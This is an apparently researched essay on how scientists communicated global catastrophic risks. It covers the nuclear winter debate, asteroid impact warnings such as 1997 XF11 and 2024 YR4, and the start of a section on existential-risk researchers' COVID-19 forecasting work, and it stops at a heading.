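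These results depended heavily on the assumptions about smoke. In the baseline case, fires burned 12,000 square kilometres of inner cities, consuming 10 grams of material per square centimetre and turning 1.1% of it into smoke. They also burned 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs, consuming 1.5 grams per square centimetre and turning 3.6% of it into smoke. Together, these fires would produce about 137 million tonnes of smoke, nine-tenths of it from the suburbs. Sagan put the threshold for severe climatic effects at around 100 million tonnes. If the burnt area, the fuel burned per square centimetre and the smoke fraction had each been 20% lower, the total would have been about 70 million tonnes, well below the threshold, although forest fires would have added some more.

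The result Sagan found most striking was even more sensitive to its assumptions. A war of 100 megatons, less than 1% of the world's strategic arsenal by yield, could have devastating effects if it burned the centres of 100 cities. But that case assumed that 3.3% of the burned material would rise as smoke, three times the figure for inner cities in the baseline case.

The model also had only one spatial dimension, height, so it could not show winds bringing warmth from the oceans to the land, or smoke spreading unevenly from the places that burned. The authors acknowledged this, and Sagan wrote that a three-dimensional calculation might reduce the predicted cooling by about 30%.

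### Sagan's campaign

Sagan was an astronomer at Cornell University whose television series *Cosmos* had made him one of the best-known scientists in the United States. He and his colleagues circulated a long version of the TTAPS report privately in the spring of 1983, and almost 100 scientists discussed it at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April. On 30 October, *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers across the country, published an article by Sagan on nuclear winter. The next day he and his colleagues presented the findings at a public conference in Washington, with Soviet scientists joining by satellite. The paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December, nearly eight weeks later.

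In between, Sagan appeared in a televised discussion after *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, and compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash with petrol, counting their matches. He also wrote the *Foreign Affairs* article quoted above, which cited the *Science* paper as "in press". He opened it by saying that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims, and cautioned that the calculations were not certain forecasts. He then argued that the superpowers, which had about 18,000 strategic warheads at the time, should cut their arsenals below the level that could trigger a climatic catastrophe, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads.

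Sagan also raised the possibility of human extinction, and biologists wrote in a companion paper that it could not be ruled out. Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted as long as a typical successful species, some 500 trillion people were yet to be born. By that measure, extinction would be about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. Longtermists now make the same kind of argument.

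George Rathjens, an arms control specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the TTAPS paper was published too early, and he criticised its method and conclusions. He did not oppose disarmament, and Sagan had thanked him for comments on the *Foreign Affairs* article. Some officials in the Reagan administration saw the theory as a way of pressing for arms control. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, called the theory the latest "political misuse of science" and grouped it with earlier predictions of disaster from population growth.

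The *Reason* comparison was an attempt to discredit nuclear winter by association, and it had some basis. Paul Ehrlich, the lead author of the companion paper on biology, had written *The Population Bomb*, which predicted in 1968 that mass famines would occur in the 1970s. His record was a reason for caution about the extinction claim, which relied on judgements about ecology. It had little bearing on the calculations of how much sunlight soot absorbs, which other people had done.

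The authors argued in their defence that the effects could be so large that people needed to know about them before every uncertainty was resolved. They also had more scientific support than outsiders knew. In August 1983, scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory had finished an internal study, which Burr published decades later. The scientists estimated that a major war could cool continental areas by up to 30°C and described their results as in "qualitative accord" with TTAPS. Edward Teller, the laboratory's founder, wanted to refute the theory but conceded that nobody had ruled out the possibility.

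The complaint about timing looks weak by itself, because many scientists had examined the work in April and the journal was about to print it. But the need for speed does not explain why Sagan attached a disarmament target to one of the least certain numbers in the study, or why he left the expected 30% correction out of his discussion of policy "to provide a small margin of safety". Readers of a forecast usually want the best estimate, without a safety margin. However, Sagan also left out an effect in the other direction, which might have made the cold last longer.

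The evidence that the campaign made scientists trust the authors less comes mostly from remarks by individuals. Many years later, Michael MacCracken, who had led the Livermore study, told the documentary makers Retro Report that the climatic effects were real and important but had not needed so much hype.

### The cooling shrinks

Better models soon predicted less severe cooling. MacCracken reported in May 1985 that three-dimensional simulations with 150 million tonnes of smoke still produced large temperature drops in several regions, but not the long deep freeze that TTAPS had predicted. One reason was that his simulations began in summer, whereas TTAPS had started from annual average temperatures.

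Other researchers questioned how much smoke a nuclear war would produce. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), the Defense Secretary's report to Congress, cited a study of fires around 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities. It estimated that in a July war these fires would produce about 30 times less smoke than TTAPS had assumed, and in a January war almost 300 times less. The study covered only wildfires, and the Pentagon was still trying to explain the difference.

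The best-known reply was *Nuclear Winter Reappraised*, which Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986. They used a three-dimensional model that included oceans, winds and rain. It predicted that a war in July would cool land in the northern mid-latitudes by an average of roughly 10 to 15°C, less than half of what TTAPS had found, and that a war in winter would cause much less cooling. They thought "nuclear fall" was a better name. Thompson told CBS that nothing in the simulations led him to think human extinction was a real possibility.

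A cooling of this size could still cause famine. Sagan had written in 1983, citing two agricultural scientists, that a drop of 12 to 15°C would by itself eliminate wheat and corn production in the United States. In 1988 a government committee reviewed a large international study of the effects on farming and concluded that the study had, if anything, understated the damage to food supplies. Thompson and Schneider had given strong reasons to doubt extreme cold and human extinction, but much weaker ones to doubt mass starvation.

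The public seems to have missed this distinction. Frank von Hippel, a physicist and former chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, told Retro Report he thought many people concluded that the danger was exaggerated and that they didn't need to worry about it. A 1990 update by the TTAPS group said that later research had confirmed the basic physics but left questions about fires and smoke. By then the Cold War was ending and the subject had lost much of its urgency.

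### Smoke over Kuwait

The Gulf War of 1991 seemed to offer a partial test of the nuclear winter theory. When Iraq threatened to burn Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan and others warned that the smoke might rise high enough to spread over South Asia and damage its harvests. Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the sky and cooled the ground around the Gulf, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and the feared damage to harvests did not happen. Sagan later admitted the mistake in a book.

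The prediction depended partly on self-lofting, in which sunlight heats black smoke and makes it rise. The Kuwaiti smoke did not rise nearly as far as Sagan had feared, which was evidence that large quantities of soot don't always lift themselves into the stratosphere. It was also evidence against the judgement of people who had expressed confidence on television.

The Kuwait oil fires were weaker evidence about burning cities because the wells burned for months as separate fires scattered across a desert. A firestorm joins many fires into one column of hot air, which may carry smoke much higher before sunlight begins to act on it. Under the right conditions, sunlight can then heat the smoke and lift it further. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites satellite observations of smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 that climbed far into the stratosphere. Neither the Kuwaiti nor the Canadian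 fires show how much soot a bombed city would produce.

The failure nevertheless hurt the theory's reputation. An unsigned online article, *Nuclear winter* (2019), claims that no new papers on the subject appeared for more than a decade afterward. If so, embarrassment is one possible reason. Another is that the Cold War had ended and governments had little interest in paying for the work. The same group of modellers later calculated that even 100 firestorms the size of Hiroshima's could cause a small nuclear winter.

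### What governments did with the warning

The strongest claims of influence concern the Soviet Union. Von Hippel said Mikhail Gorbachev had testified that nuclear winter increased his concern about nuclear war and the arms race. *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* reports that Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, told the historian Zubok that leading scientists had warned of nuclear disaster and that Soviet leaders understood disarmament was mandatory. Shevardnadze was speaking of nuclear disaster generally, which could include fears from before 1983. Both men were also looking back, and retired statesmen may prefer to attribute their decisions to science rather than to a shortage of money.

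Records from the time give less support. In December 1984, American intelligence analysts described Soviet research on nuclear winter as derivative and expected no change in Soviet weapons policy. But they acknowledged in their assessment, reproduced in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*, that they did not know Soviet leaders' private views. The assessment also predates Gorbachev's rise to power by three months, so it cannot settle what he believed.

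President Reagan took the idea seriously enough to repeat it. In February 1984 he told Neil Kinnock, the leader of the British Labour Party, that nuclear winter was "theoretically possible", according to a secret American memorandum. A year later he told an interviewer that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war would "wipe out the Earth as we know it", and recalled the snow that fell in July after a volcanic eruption. He was answering a question about missile defence (Reagan Library transcript, 1985). He had announced his missile defence programme in March 1983, seven months before Sagan's conference, and was now using the scientists' warning to support it.

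The Pentagon did much the same. Congress had ordered it to assess the science and the consequences for policy. Weinberger accepted that a major war might cool the northern mid-latitudes but said that nobody could predict by how much. He concluded that American policy remained "fundamentally sound", and added that even a limited missile defence might reduce the climatic effects more than any arms cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon. Reagan's science adviser called the report "mostly mush", and Senator William Cohen, who had asked for a thorough evaluation, complained that it was only 17 pages long.

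The nuclear winter warning had even less influence on war planning. In the late 1980s the physicist Harold Brode offered the military models for predicting fire damage from nuclear weapons. Officials declined to adopt them, partly because of cost but mainly, Burr explains, because they could achieve the required destruction without counting fire. The plans therefore left out fire, the process that causes nuclear winter. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported in 1986 that there was no consensus on the need to change policy.

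The warning led Livermore and the Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied weapons effects for the Pentagon, to begin large research projects, although the agencies cut a proposed $50 million for further work to a few million. Weinberger's adviser on nuclear weapons said the Pentagon and scientists in general should feel "a bit chagrined" at having overlooked smoke. TTAPS thus convinced many officials that the problem was real, but it did not persuade them to give up any weapons.

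### Assessment by committee

Before TTAPS appeared, the Pentagon had commissioned a panel of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to review the evidence. The panel's December 1984 report found a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone and listed the main uncertainties, but gave no firm forecast. NBC announced that the panel agreed with Sagan, and three months later Weinberger said that its findings were consistent with his own. Both sides could accept the report because it made no recommendations about weapons policy, and each could quote the findings that supported its view.

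Congress asked for a new study in its defence legislation for 2021, and the National Academies published it as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The study committee considered four scenarios, from a single explosion to a war with 2,000 warheads, and observed that many older studies had assumed far larger arsenals than exist today. It found especially large uncertainties about fires and their smoke, and about how societies would respond. Researchers lack good data on the flammable material in modern cities, and existing models often cannot predict how high the smoke would rise.

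The committee did no modelling and did not estimate how much any of its four war scenarios would cool the world. It recommended that several groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists already do. This would show whether a forecast depends on one team's assumptions, which was the main worry about TTAPS. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that the message at the public launch was to consider the whole range of possible outcomes and focus less on extreme cases. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) shows that scientists still disagree.

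A formal assessment differs from the TTAPS campaign mainly in who makes the choices. Sagan and his colleagues chose their question, did the calculation and decided when to announce it, and Sagan then recommended a policy. Congress set the question for the 2025 committee, whose members reviewed other people's work and had to agree on a common text. This process makes it harder for one person's politics to shape the result, but it is slow and gives the sponsor influence. The study excluded radioactive fallout, and its first phase used classified information that outsiders cannot check. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, paid for the study. None of this shows bias, but a sceptic in a country without nuclear weapons might want a different sponsor.

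The United Nations is now preparing an assessment of the effects of nuclear war that may satisfy such sceptics. Its last comparable study dates from 1988. Ireland and New Zealand introduced the resolution for the new assessment with a coalition of 48 countries, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. According to the UN disarmament office's web page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the Secretary-General appointed 21 experts from government nominations and a public call. They serve as individuals, and their remit includes radiation, climate, farming and public health. Governments have also turned to international expert assessment for AI.

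The panel first met in September 2025, and UNODA's timetable lists another session in Geneva for September 2026. Its report is due in 2027. One of its deputy chairs, Masao Tomonaga, is a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki. After the first meeting he told reporters that the panel hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). Few people have more right to speak about nuclear war, but he was announcing a conclusion that the panel had not yet examined and that Thompson had rejected in 1986. If the final report supports him, governments that dislike it will be able to quote his remark as evidence that the panel prejudged the question.

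## Asteroid impact: from ridicule to a NASA programme

Astronomers who predict an asteroid's path can check their prediction by observing the asteroid again a week later. This gave them a way to earn credibility that most researchers on global catastrophes lack. Nobody can test a forecast of nuclear winter, for example, without burning cities. Even so, many officials treated asteroid impacts as a joke into the 1990s, and the astronomers' first warning to make headlines around the world was mistaken.

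### The giggle factor

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel reported in *Science* that clay laid down when the dinosaurs died out was unusually rich in iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in meteorites. They concluded that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had hit the Earth and raised enough dust to darken the sky. Luis Alvarez had a Nobel Prize in physics, but many palaeontologists resisted the theory for a decade, until geologists identified a buried crater of the right age in Mexico.

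An extinction 66 million years ago gave governments little reason to act, but smaller impacts gave them more. *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1999) says that an asteroid more than a mile wide hits the Earth every few hundred thousand years and could threaten civilisation. It also says that impacts, averaged over time, would kill hundreds of people a year, about as many as some familiar natural hazards do. Chapman, an asteroid scientist, had helped make these estimates and wanted governments to take them seriously.

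In 1992 a NASA committee chaired by the astronomer David Morrison proposed the Spaceguard Survey, an international telescope search for asteroids wider than one kilometre. NASA did little in response. Chapman suspected that the agency feared the "giggle factor" in news reports, and one of its senior officials thought the hazard had no scientific importance. Weapons scientists were more enthusiastic, and discussed how to intercept asteroids at a conference organised by Los Alamos. Because the Cold War had just ended, critics suspected the weapons scientists of looking for a new enemy.

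In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth. After that it was harder to argue that big impacts happened only in the distant past. A second NASA committee updated the Spaceguard proposal in 1995, but NASA was still spending only about $1.5 million a year on the search when the alarm came.

### The alarm of March 1998

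Brian Marsden directed the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects measurements of asteroid positions for the International Astronomical Union (IAU). On 11 March 1998 he sent astronomers a circular about 1997 XF11, an asteroid one or two kilometres wide that observers in Arizona had found three months earlier. He calculated that it would pass about 46,000 km from the Earth in October 2028, and wrote that it was "virtually certain" to come closer than the Moon. In a note for journalists he added that a collision was "not entirely out of the question". He had not checked any of this with outside colleagues.

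Several astronomers quickly estimated the chance of impact by dividing the Earth's cross-section by the area of a circle as wide as Marsden's quoted uncertainty, and got at least 0.1%. However, the region where the asteroid might pass was a strip more than a thousand times longer than it was wide. The asteroid's position along the strip was very uncertain, but the whole strip missed the Earth.

Donald Yeomans and Paul Chodas, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), found this within hours. They first had to ask Marsden for the latest measurements, because he usually withheld new data for a month. Chapman (1998) recounts in *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998* that two astronomers asked Marsden that evening to publish a correction and that he refused. At noon the next day he was still telling reporters that the asteroid could hit.

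Later on 12 March a JPL astronomer reported finding the asteroid on photographs from 1990. Using positions spanning eight years instead of three months, both teams calculated that it would miss Earth by almost a million kilometres. JPL's *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998) announced a "zero probability" of impact, and the *New York Post* printed the headline "Kiss Your Asteroid Goodbye!" Marsden's associate Daniel Green admitted to the *Washington Post*, "It sounded like we didn't have our act together" (Sawyer, *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System*). Columbia University's *Run for your lives! (Uh, never mind.)* reported that many asteroid scientists were still blaming each other by email weeks later.

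Marsden (1999) defended the announcement in *1997 XF11*. The announcement had led colleagues to the 1990 photographs, and he calculated that without them there would have been roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of an impact some years after 2028. Chodas agreed with that figure, but it was a hundredth of the chance that readers had inferred, it applied to different years, and Marsden calculated it only afterwards. Although Chapman was not neutral (he had telephoned Marsden during the alarm and begged him to compare notes with JPL), his main point holds up. The Finnish astronomer Karri Muinonen used a different method and found that data from December 1997 already ruled out a collision in 2028. The annual report of the Central Bureau for Astronomical Telegrams, which Marsden signed, attributed the words "virtually certain" to the hasty use of too small a margin of error.

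### Checking before announcing

After the alarm, Marsden released more data, faster, and other researchers began to calculate future close approaches routinely. The IAU set up a voluntary review of impact predictions. By December 2001 its technical team had five members, including Chodas, Yeomans and Muinonen (IAU, 2001). NASA suggested that astronomers give its officials about a day's notice before any public warning, and some commentators called this secrecy.

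Andrea Milani of the University of Pisa soon met the same suspicion. In 1999 he found that the asteroid 1999 AN10 had about a one in a billion chance of hitting the Earth decades later. As Marsden's critics had wanted, he sent his paper to colleagues, gave them two weeks to object, and then put it on his website without publicity. The moderator of an internet forum found it there and alleged a cover-up, and newspapers around the world picked up the story.

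Astronomers have since reduced this problem by posting impact probabilities online. JPL and two European centres now calculate them separately and compare their answers when an object looks significant.

### From a survey to a defence office

The mistaken warning about XF11 helped the search for asteroids. Asteroid impacts became the second most common subject of the public's messages to NASA's chief, after the "Face on Mars". In May 1998 a NASA official promised a House subcommittee that the agency would find 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre within about ten years. Two Hollywood films about impacts came out that spring and summer, so the warning was not the only influence. NASA said it had doubled its spending on the search, and Chapman thought spending needed to double again.

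Astronomers knew of perhaps 15 to 20% of these large asteroids in 1999. They passed 90% around 2011, a little late. In 2005 Congress had set a harder target of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020. NASA missed it, and by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half. They knew of more than 37,000 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes in January 2025, according to *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* (Howells, 2025). NASA plans to launch a space telescope for the search, NEO Surveyor, no earlier than September 2027.

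In January 2016 NASA created a Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which pays for asteroid surveys and coordinates the government's response to threats. It rehearses that response with the federal disaster agency and others, and SatNews (2024) reported on their fifth exercise. In September 2022 NASA crashed the DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and posed no danger to Earth. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about half an hour, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success.

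### The Torino scale and 2024 YR4

Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed a scale to tell the public how seriously to take a predicted impact. Astronomers endorsed it at a meeting in Turin in June 1999 and named it after the city. It combines the probability of a collision within the next century with the energy the object would release.

| Torino rating | Meaning | Objects whose highest rating fell here |
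|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible chance, or an object too small to do damage | Nearly all |
| 1 | Collision extremely unlikely; no cause for public concern | A few each year |
| 2–4 | Astronomers should pay attention; 3 and 4 mean a chance of at least 1% of local (3) or regional (4) destruction | 2004 VD17 (2), 2024 YR4 (3), Apophis (4) |
| 5–7 | Serious but uncertain threat of regional or global damage | None |
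| 8–10 | Certain collision, with local (8), regional (9) or global (10) damage | None |

An error in calculating the impact probability can produce a wrong rating on the scale. Binzel rated XF11 at 3.5 on an earlier five-point version because he used the mistaken 0.1% estimate.

A telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. The asteroid is about 60 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city but not to threaten civilisation. The chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1% in late January, which made it the first object in twenty years to reach level 3 on the Torino scale of impact hazard. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, then notified the United Nations, which it had previously done only in exercises. The estimate from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025. It was below 1% two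 days later and down to 0.004% on 24 February.

*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) describes how the agencies handled the publicity. The European Space Agency advised its partners to give the known facts, avoid speculation and point out that a 1% chance of impact is a 99% chance of a miss. NASA posted updates but would not publish a map of places the asteroid might hit, because such a map leaves out the much larger region of space where it would pass safely. An amateur published a fairly accurate map anyway, and a newspaper redrew it to include countries that were not on the original.

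Borzych judged the episode "generally a public relations success". He was an American air force colonel on a fellowship at NASA, so the agency was in effect assessing itself, and he relied on press articles, emails and interviews with specialists instead of asking members of the public what they had understood. A researcher writing for Georgia Tech thought the information was accurate but people could not always tell what it meant. The Independent recalled that by February reports regularly called the asteroid a "city killer".

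For another year the asteroid had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. The James Webb Space Telescope photographed it in February 2026, when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground, and NASA (2026) announced that it would miss the Moon by about 21,200 km. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) also ruled out any collision with the Earth over the next 100 years. In September, Farnocchia (2026) repeated in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* that neither the Earth nor the Moon is at risk.

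### The arithmetic of false alarms

Reporters kept asking why the probability of impact rose before it fell. Suppose astronomers know that an asteroid will pass through some point on a line 1.27 million km long, and every point is equally likely. The Earth, which is about 12,700 km wide, covers 1% of the line. New observations then shorten the line to a third of its length. There is a one in three chance that the Earth still lies on it, in which case the probability of impact rises to 3%. Otherwise it drops to zero. Of 100 asteroids that reach 1%, about 33 will rise to 3%, and one of those will hit.

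Experts could warn people in advance that an asteroid's estimated chance of impact might rise before it fell. In slides from a meeting on 4 February 2025, IAWN (2025) gave a worst case of more than 20% for the asteroid 2024 YR4 but said that the probability was likely to fall below 0.1%.

Neither XF11 nor 2024 YR4 will hit Earth, so both warnings were false alarms, but only the XF11 warning was wrong when astronomers gave it. If astronomers correctly give each of 100 asteroids a 3% chance of impact, about 97 will miss, and people who judge each warning by its outcome will count 97 failures. A single miss is almost no evidence against the forecaster, because it was 97% likely if the estimate was right and 99.7% likely if the true risk was ten times smaller. A hundred misses in a row would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is about 5% if the estimates are right and 74% if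 they are ten times too high.

Trust should therefore rest on calibration, which means that events given a 3% chance happen about 3% of the time. This is hard to check because only two asteroids have reached level 3 in the past 25 years. At that rate, collecting 100 such warnings would take more than a thousand years. Even if new telescopes find asteroids ten times faster, it could take a century.

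Astronomers can check the same calculations in other ways. When the Webb telescope found 2024 YR4 again after eight months, the asteroid was well within the margin of error of its predicted position. In October 2008 astronomers correctly predicted, less than a day ahead, that a very small asteroid would enter the atmosphere over Sudan.

### How low should the bar be?

Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals already apply this reasoning when they examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than examining a healthy person.

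Simple arithmetic supports him. A precaution that costs $1 million and removes a risk of losing $1 billion is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 1 in 1,000. If the possible loss is $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 1 in 1 million.

Price was replying to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI catastrophe. He suggested the accident rate of commercial flights, roughly one in 10 million, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. He also put the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss such a danger, even if they are experts.

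The obvious objection is that a threshold this low lets through too many alarms. Almost any danger that someone can describe will meet it, because hardly anyone can prove that a probability is below one in 10 million. Many of the alarms will also be mistakes. If one calculation in 1,000 contains a serious error that looks like a threat, and one asteroid in 100,000 is a real threat, errors will produce about 100 times as many alarms as real threats will. Chapman made a similar point about XF11, and thought it irresponsible to insist on calculated odds smaller than about one in a billion when a computer fault or human error is so much more likely. Under Price's principle, an official should not dismiss a warning out of hand. The principle is less help in choosing among fifty such warnings, or in dealing with the fear of crying wolf, which AI researchers also know.

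Asteroid specialists handle this with several thresholds. An object at level 1 gets more telescope time. IAWN warns governments when an object wider than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting. Space agencies consider planning a mission when an object with that chance of hitting is wider than 50 metres and the impact is less than 50 years away. 2024 YR4 met all these conditions, but the agencies put off formal planning until the spring because they expected better data by then and would lose little time. This system keeps Price's low threshold for observation, which is cheap, and sets a higher one for public warnings, which damage credibility if they come too often.

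### Conditions that helped

Asteroids are unusually easy to turn into a government programme because astronomers can count them and rule them out as threats one by one. In 1998, Chapman estimated that finding 90% of the large ones would probably cut the chance of an undiscovered one hitting Earth within 30 years from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Officials could therefore show progress every year without having to deflect an asteroid.

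The physics was not in dispute either. Engineers use the same equations to steer spacecraft, and the three centres' first estimates for 2024 YR4 were within 20% of each other. The scientists who argued over nuclear winter did not agree nearly as closely on how much smoke a burning city produces. The first steps were also cheap, threatened no industry and required no army to give up a weapon.

Deflecting asteroids was more divisive than surveying them. Carl Sagan warned that a government able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and others objected to keeping nuclear explosives for the purpose. The survey could go ahead without these objections being resolved. Steven Mew of the Australian Science Media Centre reported during the 2024 YR4 episode that it was still unclear who was responsible for planetary defence.

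Even with these advantages, governments are still not fully prepared for an asteroid threat. NASA engineers calculated that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could in theory have reached the asteroid 2024 YR4 well before its next approach in 2028, but the engineer who led the study said that nobody could have got such a mission ready in time.

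## COVID-19: existential-risk researchers advise on a real crisis

When the new coronavirus spread in early 2020, governments had weeks to prepare, and some existential-risk researchers put their usual work aside to advise them. CSER, the Cambridge centre, treated the pandemic as a case study of how humanity responds to global risks, though it did not think the pandemic could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The pandemic was also a quick test of the researchers' theories about how governments and universities fail in a crisis.

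The best-documented attempt is EpidemicForecasting, a project that Jan Kulveit started with colleagues from the Future of Humanity Institute and friends from the Czech effective altruism association. Kulveit, who had trained as a physicist, left his work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, for a full year. He is also the main source on what the project achieved, through *What we tried* (2022) and its companion posts on the EA Forum, several of them written with his colleague Gavin Leech. Confidentiality agreements kept him from saying much about the government he advised. He estimated, without giving a calculation, that the work he described made up between a "large portion" and a "majority" of what effective altruists achieved against COVID in the first 18 months.

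### Forecasters and epidemic models

Kulveit expected epidemic modelling to fail decision-makers, mainly because of how the modelling would be done and shared. Modellers would keep their raw results private, so nobody outside could check or improve them. Academic groups would advise prestigious clients such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), while most developing countries would get little help. Officials would see one model at a time and couldn't tell how far to trust it. Many models would use the number of confirmed cases where they needed the number of infections, and would understate the uncertainty in their results. Many forecasts would also include a guess about what governments would do, making them hard for a government to use when deciding how to act.

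He wrote afterwards that all of this had come true. Specialists' work partly supports him. In *Epidemic tracking and forecasting*, Rosenfeld and Tibshirani (2021) wrote that even "COVID-19 cases" was defined differently in different places, and admitted that a decade of official forecasting exercises had paid little attention to how people change their behaviour. But in the United States a public Forecast Hub collected predictions from many teams, so the lack of comparisons between models was not universal.

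For the project, superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, estimated quantities that nobody could yet measure, such as the true number of infections in a few countries. The team used simple mathematical models to extend these estimates to the rest of the world. The estimated number of infections was often ten to a hundred times the number of confirmed cases. The team then fed the results into a large epidemic model and put the output on a website, where users could choose how strong the response would be and see how the epidemic might develop.

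According to Kulveit, these were for a time the best estimates in the world. He also said that blood surveys later showed the forecasters had been closer to the truth than much of the published research. This is hard to check because the team never found the time to write up some of its results. David Manheim, a pandemic researcher whom Kulveit thanked as a contributor, wrote in *A Personal (Interim) COVID-19 Postmortem* (2020) that the early forecasts of Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, had been far too optimistic. He now thought superforecasters were worse at noticing rare events than he had hoped. Both men could be right, since noticing that a pandemic is coming is a different task from estimating infections once it has arrived.

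The website spread widely in some countries, though not English-speaking ones, and the team soon received more requests for help than it could handle. The team gave priority to clients with the largest populations. It advised several regional governments in Pakistan and joined a modelling consortium of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention. It turned down the health ministry of another country with more than 100 million people, as well as smaller countries and charities.

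The team also advised a large vaccine manufacturer on where to run its trials. A vaccine trial cannot finish until enough participants have caught the disease, so a company has to predict months ahead where infections will be high. Kulveit thought beforehand that this was an excellent opportunity, but COVID was so common in so many places that the choice of sites mattered little.

In June 2020, the team wanted to build a public forecast that would warn Western countries of new waves about three months ahead. An outside funder offered $100,000, but Oxford could not accept it in a form that let the team hire forecasters in time, and the funder could not give it to a charity it had not vetted. No effective altruist funder funded the project either. A health ministry was asking for the project's help, but that did not make grant administrators see it as safe to fund.

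### Which restrictions worked?

Governments wanted to know which of their restrictions were slowing the epidemic. On 30 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published an influential estimate of the restrictions' combined effect, but its dataset was too small to separate the effects of individual measures. The team used the word "lockdown" for the whole package, and Kulveit thought this encouraged people to see the choice as lockdown or nothing.

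His own group had started on the same problem in mid-March. *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the results in *Science* on 15 December. The data covered 34 European countries and seven others, from 22 January 2020 to no later than 30 May. Two authors independently looked up the date of every measure in every country, and the team then resolved the differences. Because countries introduced measures in different orders, there were many days on which a country had one measure in force but not another, an average of 504 for each pair of measures.

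The model works backwards. People die about three weeks after infection and receive a positive test about 11 days after it, so the daily counts of deaths and cases show roughly how many people caught the virus on earlier days. The growth in infections gives the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people that each infected person infects. An epidemic shrinks when R is below 1. The model then relates changes in R to the measures in force, assuming that each one multiplies R by a constant factor:

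R = R₀ × (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × …

Here R₀ is the value without any measures, about 3.3 on average, and each e is the reduction that one measure brings.

| Measure | Estimated reduction in R | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0 to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% | 12 to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17 to 60% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed, such as bars | 18% | −8 to 40% |
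| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16 to 54% |
| Stay-at-home order, on top of all the others | 13% | −5 to 31% |

The intervals are wide partly because they include differences between countries. Suppose a country closes its schools, universities and high-risk businesses and limits gatherings to ten people. On the central estimates, R falls to

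3.3 × 0.62 × 0.82 × 0.58 ≈ 0.97,

which is just low enough for the epidemic to shrink. Adding a stay-at-home order would bring it to about 0.85. The authors concluded that some countries might have controlled the first wave without ordering people to stay at home.

The researchers repeated the analysis under 206 different sets of assumptions. Closing schools and universities reduced R by more than 35% in 96% of them, and the additional effect of a stay-at-home order was below 17.5% in 96%. They also listed limitations that these checks could not address. People may have become more careful on their own, or because school closures convinced them the danger was serious. The data could not separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing universities, and did not cover testing and contact tracing. The results were a poor guide to what would happen when a government lifted a measure.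 FHI had made a bolder claim earlier that year, announcing the first draft as vital evidence for governments deciding which measures to lift and in what order.

Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research, counted 13,164 X users who shared the paper, and Kulveit said that civil servants in several governments used it.

### How the estimates held up

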